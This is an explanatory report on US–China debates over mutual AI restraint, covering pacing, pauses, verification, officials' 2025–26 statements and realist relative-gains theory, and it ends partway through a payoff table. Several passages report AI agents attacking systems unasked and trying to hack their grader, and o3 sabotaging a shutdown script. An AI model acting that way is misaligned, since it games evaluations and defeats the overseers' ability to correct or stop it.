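# Arguments that US–China mutual AI restraint is naive or self-defeating

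## What mutual restraint means and why critics call it naive

Mutual AI restraint is a limit on advanced AI development that binds both the United States and China, with each country's compliance depending on the other's. The two are the world's leading AI powers, so proposals for an international limit usually start with them. Supporters include AI researchers, some company executives and several policy groups, who fear that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. Critics reply that China would not comply with such an agreement and that the attempt would leave the United States weaker.

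Under unilateral restraint, by contrast, one country accepts limits whatever the other does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a pause in AI development want a mutual one. Even the campaign group PauseAI asks primarily for an international treaty that China would also sign. The distinction is a little blurred, however, because some supporters would start with domestic limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, suggests that domestic regulation might come first and international coordination later.

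### The technology and the fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models by running vast amounts of data through them and adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Training requires compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it.

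The US government tries to protect that lead with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In November 2026, the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had also just moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing the chips.

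Developers can gain ground through distillation as well as through chips. In distillation, they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. White House officials accused Chinese companies of doing this after the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it. China has put such models at the centre of its global AI strategy, while the leading American labs mostly keep their weights private.

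Most proposals for restraint stem from the fear of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. This became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, warned that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He was also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. By then, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to pace development.

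Some of the harshest critics of restraint share some of this worry. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in seven. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to control the spread of the most advanced systems, but they want the United States to do that by denying China the technology, not by signing a treaty.

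### Four proposals that the debate runs together

Talks and warning channels are the least demanding form of restraint. The two governments would exchange views on AI risks and keep a line open for emergencies, without giving up anything either wants to build. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed an "AI red phone", a working group, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a joint declaration that both sides should publish their research on keeping AI under control. Many critics of restraint do not object to measures this limited. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes hotlines and voluntary norms, and warns only against letting them become enforceable limits.

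Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Amodei's version has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check that the companies follow their own safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The hard part is specifying what should slow down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists several candidates, including thresholds for what a model can do and the share of compute used to build new systems rather than run current ones. As of mid-September, the industry had not settled on any of them.

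One possible form of mutual restraint is a cap on the compute a developer may use to train a single model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, analyses such an agreement between China and the members of NATO. The cap would slow progress without halting it, since better data and algorithms would still improve models. The signatories would raise the cap in steps as they became satisfied that development was safe. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that no country could switch off another's data centres, so reputation would be the main reason to comply.

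A verified pause goes further, in that both countries stop developing more capable models, keep using the ones they have, and check on each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, want Washington and Beijing to lead a group of countries that would limit the size of training runs and restrict some kinds of research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a timetable called Plan A. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Anthropic, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, says any real pause would require several well-funded labs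 in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

A ban on superintelligence has a narrower target and possibly a much longer life. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes the target as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want the prohibition to stay until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement is a single sentence, with nothing in it on enforcement or on how anyone would recognise the forbidden line before a developer crossed it. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China is therefore a dialogue about AI,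 and has no special connection to this ban.)

An objection can defeat one of these proposals and be irrelevant to another. For example, a country that secretly violated a five-year pause would have up to five years to build a lead, but it couldn't build one by breaking the rules of a hotline.

### The objections in their strongest form

The most common objection is that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing would sign a treaty intending to cheat. They also argue that, whatever Beijing intends, American law would hold American companies to the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that nobody enforced it in China. Even two friendlier governments would be tempted to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause that benefits both countries by reducing their development spending and their risk of catastrophe. In that model, each country still has an incentive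 to advance in secret.

Critics also charge that China would use talks to catch up. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get technology it lacks. McGuire puts China eight months behind, so it would benefit from anything that halts US progress. It would benefit even more if Washington loosened its chip controls in exchange for an agreement. McGuire considers that exchange as a possible route to a deal but rejects it.

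Other critics care most about which country would lead in AI under mutual restraint. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, sees privacy, human agency and the relationship between individuals and the state as part of what the rivalry will decide. If that is right, restraint that ended the United States' lead would do lasting harm even if it made AI safer in the meantime. Holding this view does not require opposing restraint, and Anthropic has also said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

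Another problem is relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Even if both governments are honest and a deal would make both safer, each must ask whether the other would gain more, because the other might use the difference against it. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China, for its part, to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing may therefore reject a deal that preserves the American lead, while Washington may reject one that lets China close the gap, and it is unclear whether any deal would be acceptable to both.

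Finally, critics say that nobody could check compliance. The R Street Institute argues that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage for inspectors to measure, since the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. Dodge and Hochberg add that a single model can do legal work, phishing and protein design in the same day, and an inspector would see no difference. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section of their article containing this passage.) They also say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are unsuited to inspections or ceilings. Yet they recommend strict export controls, which also require someone to track chips, and they concede that current enforcement leaks. Leicht and Singer make a weaker claim, that the science of verification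 is "nascent" and its technical limits are not yet clear.

### Naive or self-defeating

Critics often call mutual restraint both naive and self-defeating. The first charge means that the parties would not keep the agreement, or would never reach one worth keeping. The second means that trying for restraint would leave the restrained side worse off than if it had never tried. Either charge can be true without the other. Setting up a hotline that Beijing never answers would be naive, but it would do little harm. A pause could hurt the United States even if both sides faithfully kept it, for instance if a third country used the time to catch up.

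The argument that the United States would lose if China cheated assumes that the secret programme would make real progress, that this progress would matter militarily or economically, and that it would come before the United States noticed and started building again. The R Street Institute supports the argument by citing Japan's open exit from the interwar naval treaties and the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. It concludes that the party that honours an agreement ends up constrained while the party that defects gains an edge. Neither the R Street Institute nor Dodge and Hochberg estimates how large that edge would be in AI, or how quickly a rival could respond.

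McGuire's position shows why it helps to keep the accusations apart. He writes that any agreement with China today would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to abide by it. But he thinks Beijing would be far more likely to comply if the United States first extended its lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, because superior American AI would make it fear detection and reprisal. In his view, then, the difficulty of verification depends on the size of the lead, and his objection is about timing. He wants an agreement eventually, but believes that seeking one too early would lose the leverage needed to get it.

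Supporters answer the charge of naivety by saying that agreements between rivals do not depend on trust. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in power, that an AI system running out of control could threaten its rule, and that the party probably expects such a system to come from an American lab that is rushing. This would give Beijing a selfish reason to talk. It is unclear whether that reason is strong enough to make Beijing accept limits on its own companies, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering".

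The objections call for different kinds of evidence:

| Objection | What it would show | Evidence it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| China would cheat | Restraint is naive; also self-defeating if cheating pays off before the United States can respond | Past arms agreements; formal models of a secret advance |
| China would use talks to catch up | Seeking restraint is self-defeating | The record of US–China talks; the effect of any concessions on chips |
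| Restraint would hand power to an authoritarian state | Restraint is self-defeating | Measurements of the American lead and of who would slow down more; a judgement about political values |
| Rivals cannot accept gains that favour the other | Restraint is naive, because no deal would suit both | International relations theory; official statements |
| Nobody could check compliance | Restraint is naive | Technical work on verification; experience with inspections |

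In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). As of early December neither had committed to slowing development. An understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November concerned only human involvement in military decisions.

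## What US officials say, and whether it answers a mutual proposal

American officials who oppose slowing AI development usually cite China as the reason. They may mean that the United States must not stop while China continues, which is an objection to unilateral restraint. They may object to limits that bind both countries. Or they might welcome mutual limits but expect Beijing to refuse. Supporters of restraint accuse officials of treating mutual proposals as if they were unilateral. Officials' public statements from February 2025 to November 2026 support that accusation less than one might expect, but officials also offer little answer to the mutual proposal in them.

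### From Paris to Shenzhen

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that restricting AI now would favour established companies and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He was speaking largely to European governments, and his examples of bad regulation were the European Union's rules on online content and data protection. He did want international rules, provided that they helped AI development instead of strangling it.

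Vance's warning against partnering with authoritarian regimes is advice about whose technology to buy, and it has little bearing on whether to negotiate limits, though it looks like a rejection of any deal with China. In the passage reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused such regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, then warned that partnering with them "never pays off in the long term". The lines that follow, which RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) quotes, are about countries that let such a regime into their "information infrastructure" and about deals that seem too good to be true. Vance also said his message did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window".

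On 23 July 2025 the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes it as a policy for achieving and keeping American supremacy in the race with China. The opening lines, as quoted by Asia Times, declare a "race to achieve global dominance" and predict that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. They also call on the country to win as it won the space race. (That precedent is friendlier to agreements than it sounds. Two years before the Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.)

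In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full from AGORA, the administration told the State and Commerce departments to counter authoritarian influence in international bodies, tighten export controls and get allies to follow them. It complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or had come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The diplomacy chapter neither proposes nor argues against a limit that would bind both countries. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration conceded that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and called for government research on controlling them. So it accepted that there was a control problem but wanted to solve it at home, partly so that the military could rely on the technology.

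By May 2026 the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI directly. At the time of the Beijing summit, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing was interested in talking because of that lead. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

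Bessent rejected a pause at a public event on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, he also said that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He was due to lead the American delegation to AI talks with China later that month.

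On 13 September, days after Amodei and other company leaders had called for an AI slowdown, reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked President Trump about it. According to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), he replied that America was ahead of China and should stay there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen". A day later, in a phone call broadcast to a conference in Los Angeles, he called the matter "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes his view that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

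House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the same Sunday that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later he told reporters that AI companies could regulate themselves, and that "if they want to slow it down, they should". He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but he expected Trump and Xi to discuss the subject and said that they needed to "make commitments to one another", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

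Bessent's tone softened that autumn. In early October he was still criticising "alarmism", but he conceded that greater cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). He also planned to propose a warning system for AI incidents, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the countries. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development,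 as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

Nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on AI.

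### What each official ruled out

| Statement | On unilateral restraint | On mutual restraint | Prediction about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, February 2025 | Rejects it by implication | Rejects it by implication, since his objection covers any restriction | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Rejects it by implication | Silent, though "dominance" is hard to square with an equal limit | None |
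| Bessent, 8 September 2026 | Rejects it | Does not reject it in principle | China will not pause |
| Trump, 13–14 September | Rejects it | Rejects it by implication, since he denies the danger | None |
| Johnson, 13–15 September | Rejects a moratorium imposed by Congress | Rejects a transnational agency; expects commitments between Trump and Xi | China would overtake a United States that stopped |
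| Bessent, 10 November | Silent | Accepts shared testing methods and alerts; offers no limit on pace | The two countries' interests will not always coincide |
| Trump, 19 November | Silent | Rejects global regulation; leaves a two-country deal open | None |

None of these officials explained why a verified limit on both countries would be a bad idea. They objected explicitly to Congress, to global regulators and to stopping while China continues. Whether they would also object to a two-country deal depends on their reasons, which differ.

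Bessent said on 8 September that the United States can't pause because China won't. That reason rests on a prediction about China, so a Chinese agreement to pause would remove the obstacle. The Center for American Progress noticed this and offered two readings, a hopeful one in which Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation and a gloomier one in which the calculation would stay the same whatever Beijing did. Bessent's other remarks give the gloomier reading some support. He calls the American lead "of utmost importance", so he may not want a pause even on equal terms.

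The forecast that China would refuse may be right. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as fearmongering, though it was responding to an American executive, not to an offer from the US government. Beijing's interest in guardrails in May is weak evidence that it would accept, since China could keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals without slowing its own AI development. People also disagree about how the American lead affects the chance of a refusal. McGuire wants the United States to extend its lead before negotiating, but a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued that China has more incentive to agree now, while it trails in chips and chip factories, than it will have in two years.

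Trump's reasons have less to do with Chinese behaviour. If the danger is a hoax, a mutual limit would bring no benefit even if China complied fully. Vance's argument that restriction would paralyse a promising technology also applies whether or not China complies. Verifying China's compliance therefore wouldn't address either argument. Someone who wanted to change their minds would have to argue about how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would reduce its benefits.

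It also matters whether an official is afraid of losing or wants to win. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away expresses a fear of falling behind, and a limit that reliably held both countries in place could address that fear. The Action Plan calls for global dominance, including the power to set standards and the military benefits that come with it. An agreement that preserved a modest American lead would achieve only part of that goal, and one that produced parity would defeat it. "Whoever wins with AI wins" could express either attitude.

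Johnson said American AI companies should slow down if they wanted to, but if a moratorium would give China the advantage, a voluntary slowdown by the same companies should too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took a similar position. Garekar quotes him telling worried companies, "I support your decision to be responsible," and advising them to stop pretending that they needed permission. These views would be consistent if only one company slowed down and lost ground to its American rivals. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed slowing down by then, and according to Stanciuc those three companies build most of the American frontier models. China was therefore probably only part of the objection. Johnson and Sacks also disliked government telling companies what to do, and Sacks suspected the companies of seeking rules that would hobble newer competitors, and both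 objections would still apply if China signed an agreement.

### The charge of conflation

Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026) is a satirical dialogue about confusing a mutual pause with a unilateral one. A supporter of a pause proposes an agreement between the United States and China that each could monitor and enforce. The opponent replies that a unilateral pause would let China destroy America. The supporter explains that the pause would be mutual, and the opponent repeats the objection.

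The supporter then suggests some better objections. China might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat. The world might miss out on AI's benefits, or the economy might suffer if existing chatbots disappeared. The supporter sketches an answer to each. The two countries could design the machinery for a pause now and activate it only at an agreed red line, with "green lines" for ending the pause once the means of control were good enough. They could monitor each other's data centres, and people could keep using existing models because the pause would apply only to training new ones. The opponent addresses none of this and keeps denouncing the unilateral pause until somebody cuts off the microphone.

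Alexander supports his complaint by quoting three prominent advocates. PauseAI asks for a treaty that includes China. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that none is disadvantaged by stopping. He writes that the goal is not for a country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of protests for a pause, describes company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause, then the United States and China doing so, and then the rest of the world following.

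These quotations show what the advocates want, but not how often opponents misunderstand it, since Alexander invented the opponent. The official statements are a modest test of that, with mixed results. Bessent's claim that China would not pause is a relevant answer to a mutual proposal, and Alexander's supporter specifically asks to debate it. Johnson was talking about an "emergency moratorium" imposed by Congress. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) also quotes him urging his colleagues to resist one. Such a law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so Johnson was right to treat it as unilateral. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) presents his warning about China as an argument against regulation in general, but he was talking about a moratorium.

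Trump's answer at Doonbeg best fits the charge that US officials don't address mutual proposals. Amodei had asked for both a slowdown among democracies and negotiations with authoritarian powers, but Trump responded as though the only choice were whether to give up the American lead. Even this case is not clear-cut, because Amodei puts negotiations with China last in his sequence, and Trump could reasonably have been reacting to what would happen first.

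### Whether anyone wants the United States to stop alone

Alexander challenges his critics to name anyone who demands a unilateral pause, and promises to criticise that person as harshly as they do. Senator Bernie Sanders comes closest. In early September 2026 he called for an immediate pause on AI development, after several incidents in which AI models had gone rogue. He wrote on social media that it was irresponsible for society to let companies that admitted losing control of their technology "make these products even more advanced". The report in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* mentions no condition about China. A short post can leave out the terms of a proposal, so this doesn't establish that Sanders wants a unilateral pause, but anyone who took his words at face value would think he wanted American companies to stop now.

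The best-known advocates of a pause instead call for joint action. In the conversation *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares 2025), Soares argues that the United States, China and other countries should act together. His co-author's formula about major powers also depends on others joining, since a government can say it is willing to stop while it keeps building until enough others say the same.

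The advocates of more gradual restraint are easier to misread, and the critics have a point about them. Amodei would limit companies in democracies before any understanding with Beijing, and the AI Futures Project allows for a similar order. In Krueger's first step, company leaders agree to a "conditional" pause, but the short version that Alexander quotes doesn't specify the condition. If only the American companies have to agree, the United States could pause before China had promised anything, but if the Chinese companies have to agree too, the step is mutual from the start. Krueger says he concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down. That explains where he campaigns but doesn't settle whether the pause would depend on Chinese companies.

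The claim that nobody serious wants unilateral restraint is roughly true of a full pause with no end date. It is less true of pacing, where several serious people want the United States or its allies to move first and hope China will follow.

### When a mutual deal becomes a unilateral one

A better defence of the critics would concede that the proposals are mutual on paper but argue that, in practice, only one country would keep the agreement and be restrained by it. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about legal systems is important here, because identical promises would have quite different effects if only American courts enforced them.

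How much one-sided restraint would hurt depends on what the parties promised. The Center for American Progress, which wants both countries to publish their research on AI control, thinks the United States might benefit even if only it published, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their open-weight models safer. It limits this advice to safety research and says American companies have every right to guard their other technology. Halting the training of new models while China secretly continued would do far more harm. Showing that a one-sided pause would be dangerous therefore does little to show that one-sided publication, or a channel for reporting accidents, would be dangerous too.

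The Trump administration already accepts promises from Beijing in other areas. According to The Straits Times, the two governments have set up a Board of Trade to agree tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China has pledged to buy American farm products. If Beijing broke these promises, American officials could detect it by counting shipments and could put the tariffs back, and a missed soybean purchase would not alter the balance of power. The critics' defence is strongest if a breach of an AI agreement would be hard to detect, American restraint would continue in the meantime, and the resulting advantage would be difficult to reverse. Those are factual questions, and the answers may differ from one proposal to another. Detection and response time matter most when the concern is a secret advance.

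A critic who calls every mutual deal unilateral because China will inevitably cheat assumes the point in dispute, which is whether China would cheat under a particular set of rules. By that definition, no agreement with China could be mutual, whatever its inspections or penalties, and no evidence about how well they worked could make a difference. The critic could instead support a prediction of cheating with China's past behaviour, its incentives or gaps in monitoring.

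The other half of the defence is that the United States might adopt limits at home to get things started, then wait years for a Chinese commitment that never arrived. If China is eight months behind, as McGuire estimates, and keeps advancing at its present speed, it would catch up in eight months if American development halted completely, or in sixteen if it slowed to half speed. In practice China might take longer, since its developers learn partly by copying American models. But the basic worry is sound, because Beijing would have little reason to hurry if each month of talks brought it closer.

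How much a limit would delay the United States depends heavily on how it is drafted. If Congress had to pass another law to lift a moratorium, the moratorium could easily outlast failed negotiations. A limit that takes effect only when China adopts a matching one causes no delay during the talks, and Congress could estimate beforehand how much delay a temporary limit with a fixed end date would cause. The objection about delay is strong against proposals that ask the United States to move first and leave the end date open, but it barely applies to Yudkowsky's version, in which countries stop together once enough of them are ready.

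### How well the rhetoric predicts policy

Officials who talk about winning are evidently also willing to talk to China, so their speeches have sometimes been a poor guide to their actions. Bessent was preparing for AI talks with China in the same month that he said the United States couldn't pause. Trump dismissed the whole issue as a hoax in mid-September, then agreed with Xi on an AI alert system before the end of the month. According to the Straits Times, Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

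The administration's actions at home have also departed from what it says. In June it took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar explains that it had to use export control law because there were no laws specifically on AI safety. The Center for American Progress adds that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model, and that the administration has exempted Chinese open-weight models from what the think tank calls a secret licensing system. So the administration warns against restraining American AI while China carries on, but it had already imposed a limited restraint of that kind. It restricted the release of models but not their development, which is a much smaller concession than a pause.

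Officials said in their speeches that they would not give up speed, and the talks so far have been consistent with that. According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported before the September meeting on an American proposal to ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Johnson and Sacks wanted something similar at home. A hotline and an exchange of testing methods would also let companies keep building new models as fast as possible, so the talks are weak evidence that Washington is moving towards restraint.

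Some of the variation probably reflects the audience. Bessent told a Breitbart event that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, and told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he wanted a "constructive relationship" based on balance and reciprocity. He may have meant both. A negotiator also has a reason to sound unwilling before a meeting, because the other side would demand more if he seemed eager. A written offer to limit American development if China did the same would be much better evidence of what Washington would accept. None of the officials described such an offer in these remarks, so Bessent's prediction that China would turn one down remains untested.

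## Realist theory: relative gains and fear of a stronger rival

Realists offer a reason why a limit that both countries kept might still be bad for the United States, which those officials did not. Realists are international relations scholars who think that states compete for power because no authority above them keeps them safe. The objection about relative gains comes from their work.

### Anarchy, relative gains and Gray's paradox

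Kenneth Waltz gave realism its most influential modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no government rules over states. A threatened state has no higher authority to protect it, so it must rely on itself and be wary of any deal that would strengthen its rival more than it strengthens the state itself.

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, built a harsher theory on five assumptions: the international system is anarchic, states have some capacity to hurt each other, they can never be certain of each other's intentions, they want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. No single assumption makes states aggressive, but together they give each state a reason to fear the others and to seek as much relative power as it can get, since the strongest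 state is the safest. A rival's goodwill offers little protection because it can change quickly.

Mearsheimer calls this view offensive realism. Defensive realists, among whom he counts Waltz and Joseph Grieco, think states mainly want to keep the existing balance of power. Similarly, some American officials fear losing to China, while others want to dominate. Those who want to dominate would accept a freeze only if they doubted they could win the race.

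Grieco developed the point about gains in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), an attack on scholars who thought international institutions could make cooperation much easier. Those scholars saw cheating as the main obstacle. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco writes that a state will refuse to join an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when this means giving up "large absolute gains". If that is right, better inspections would help with cheating but would not remove a state's concern that its partners are gaining more.

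Even Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can strike agreements that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy their worries about cheating, and he cites the superpowers' Cold War arms agreements as examples. He adds that cheating is especially dangerous in military matters, because weapons can shift the balance of power quickly enough for the cheater to inflict a decisive defeat.

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist with considerable influence in Washington, was more pessimistic. Defense Secretary James Mattis called him "the most near-faultless strategist alive today" (Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray described an "Arms Control Paradox", in which the states most inclined to fight are the least interested in limiting their weapons. In Bauer's summary, arms control is possible only when it is not needed. Dodge (2026), in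 *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, quotes Gray's later statement that the antagonism creating the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail". She applies this to today's rivals, arguing that hostile countries will not accept meaningful limits on capabilities that serve their main goals.

Gray's paradox is hard to test, because a believer can treat any successful agreement as unnecessary. Lawrence Freedman's account of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, in *Whatever Happened to Arms Control?*, fits the paradox quite well. Freedman writes that both sides had realised how easily missiles could overwhelm the defences, so they were giving up something expensive and useless. But he also says that arms control was based on the insight that even bitter antagonists can share interests, notably in avoiding nuclear war.

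The paradox is most convincing for capabilities that a government wants. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose control of its own AI systems, and hostility over Taiwan does not change that. But a cap on training would also limit systems that are useful for war and commerce, and Gray's reasoning is much more convincing for those. Freedman himself expects AI to be a poor fit for the old kind of treaty because it is as civilian as it is military and largely outside state control.

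### Dodge and Hochberg's version for AI

In an article first published on 13 July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg apply Gray's reasoning to the rivalry with China. They argue that the United States and China want different world orders, and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape one. After the Cold War, American leaders largely assumed that economic liberalisation would make China politically liberal too. Instead, Dodge and Hochberg write, the Chinese Communist Party has invested in military and technological power for goals that conflict with American ones, including a planned invasion of Taiwan. Borrowing from Gray, they say that technology races "are about politics", so a treaty on the technology would leave the cause of the race in place.

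They therefore predict that states will undermine any framework that really restricts their ability to improve their relative standing. They expect China to take part in AI arms control only as far as its leaders believe it gives them a "comparative advantage", meaning an edge over the United States. Like McGuire, they think China would gain from a slowdown because it is behind. They put the chance that a treaty would actually limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

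Their main example is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. They think a country close behind the leader could use such a body to spread the leader's technology and slow the leader's work with regulation. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. This precedent is a good warning against a deal in which the United States hands over technology, but it is less relevant to a cap or a pause, which need not involve any sharing.

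Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI is even less suited to a treaty than weapons were, because the technology used for weapons is indistinguishable from the technology that the civilian economy needs. They prefer a policy of denial, which needs no Chinese consent. It would cover cloud access, software and talent as well as chips, while the United States built as fast as possible to keep "technical overmatch". They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. They also think the Trump administration is too soft on China. They say its AI Action Plan lacks a geopolitical perspective, and they see no basis for its claim that "a decent peace" with China is possible.

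### When relative gains block a deal

A simple model shows which agreements are in danger. Suppose each country can either hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both prefer joint restraint to a race.

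Suppose each country subtracts from its own payoff a fraction r of its rival's. At r = 0, it cares only about its own payoff. At r = 1, a gain for the rival hurts it as much as an equal gain of its own helps.

An equal deal is then worth 3 − 3r and a race is worth 2 − 2r, so the deal is better for any r below 1. A deal that gives a state 3 and its rival 4 is worth 3 − 4r to that state, which is better than the race only if r is below 0.5. Cheating on the equal deal while the rival complies is worth 4 − r, which is 1 + 2r more than complying.

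| r | Equal deal | Deal favouring the rival | Race | Extra gain from cheating | Highest tolerable chance that the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
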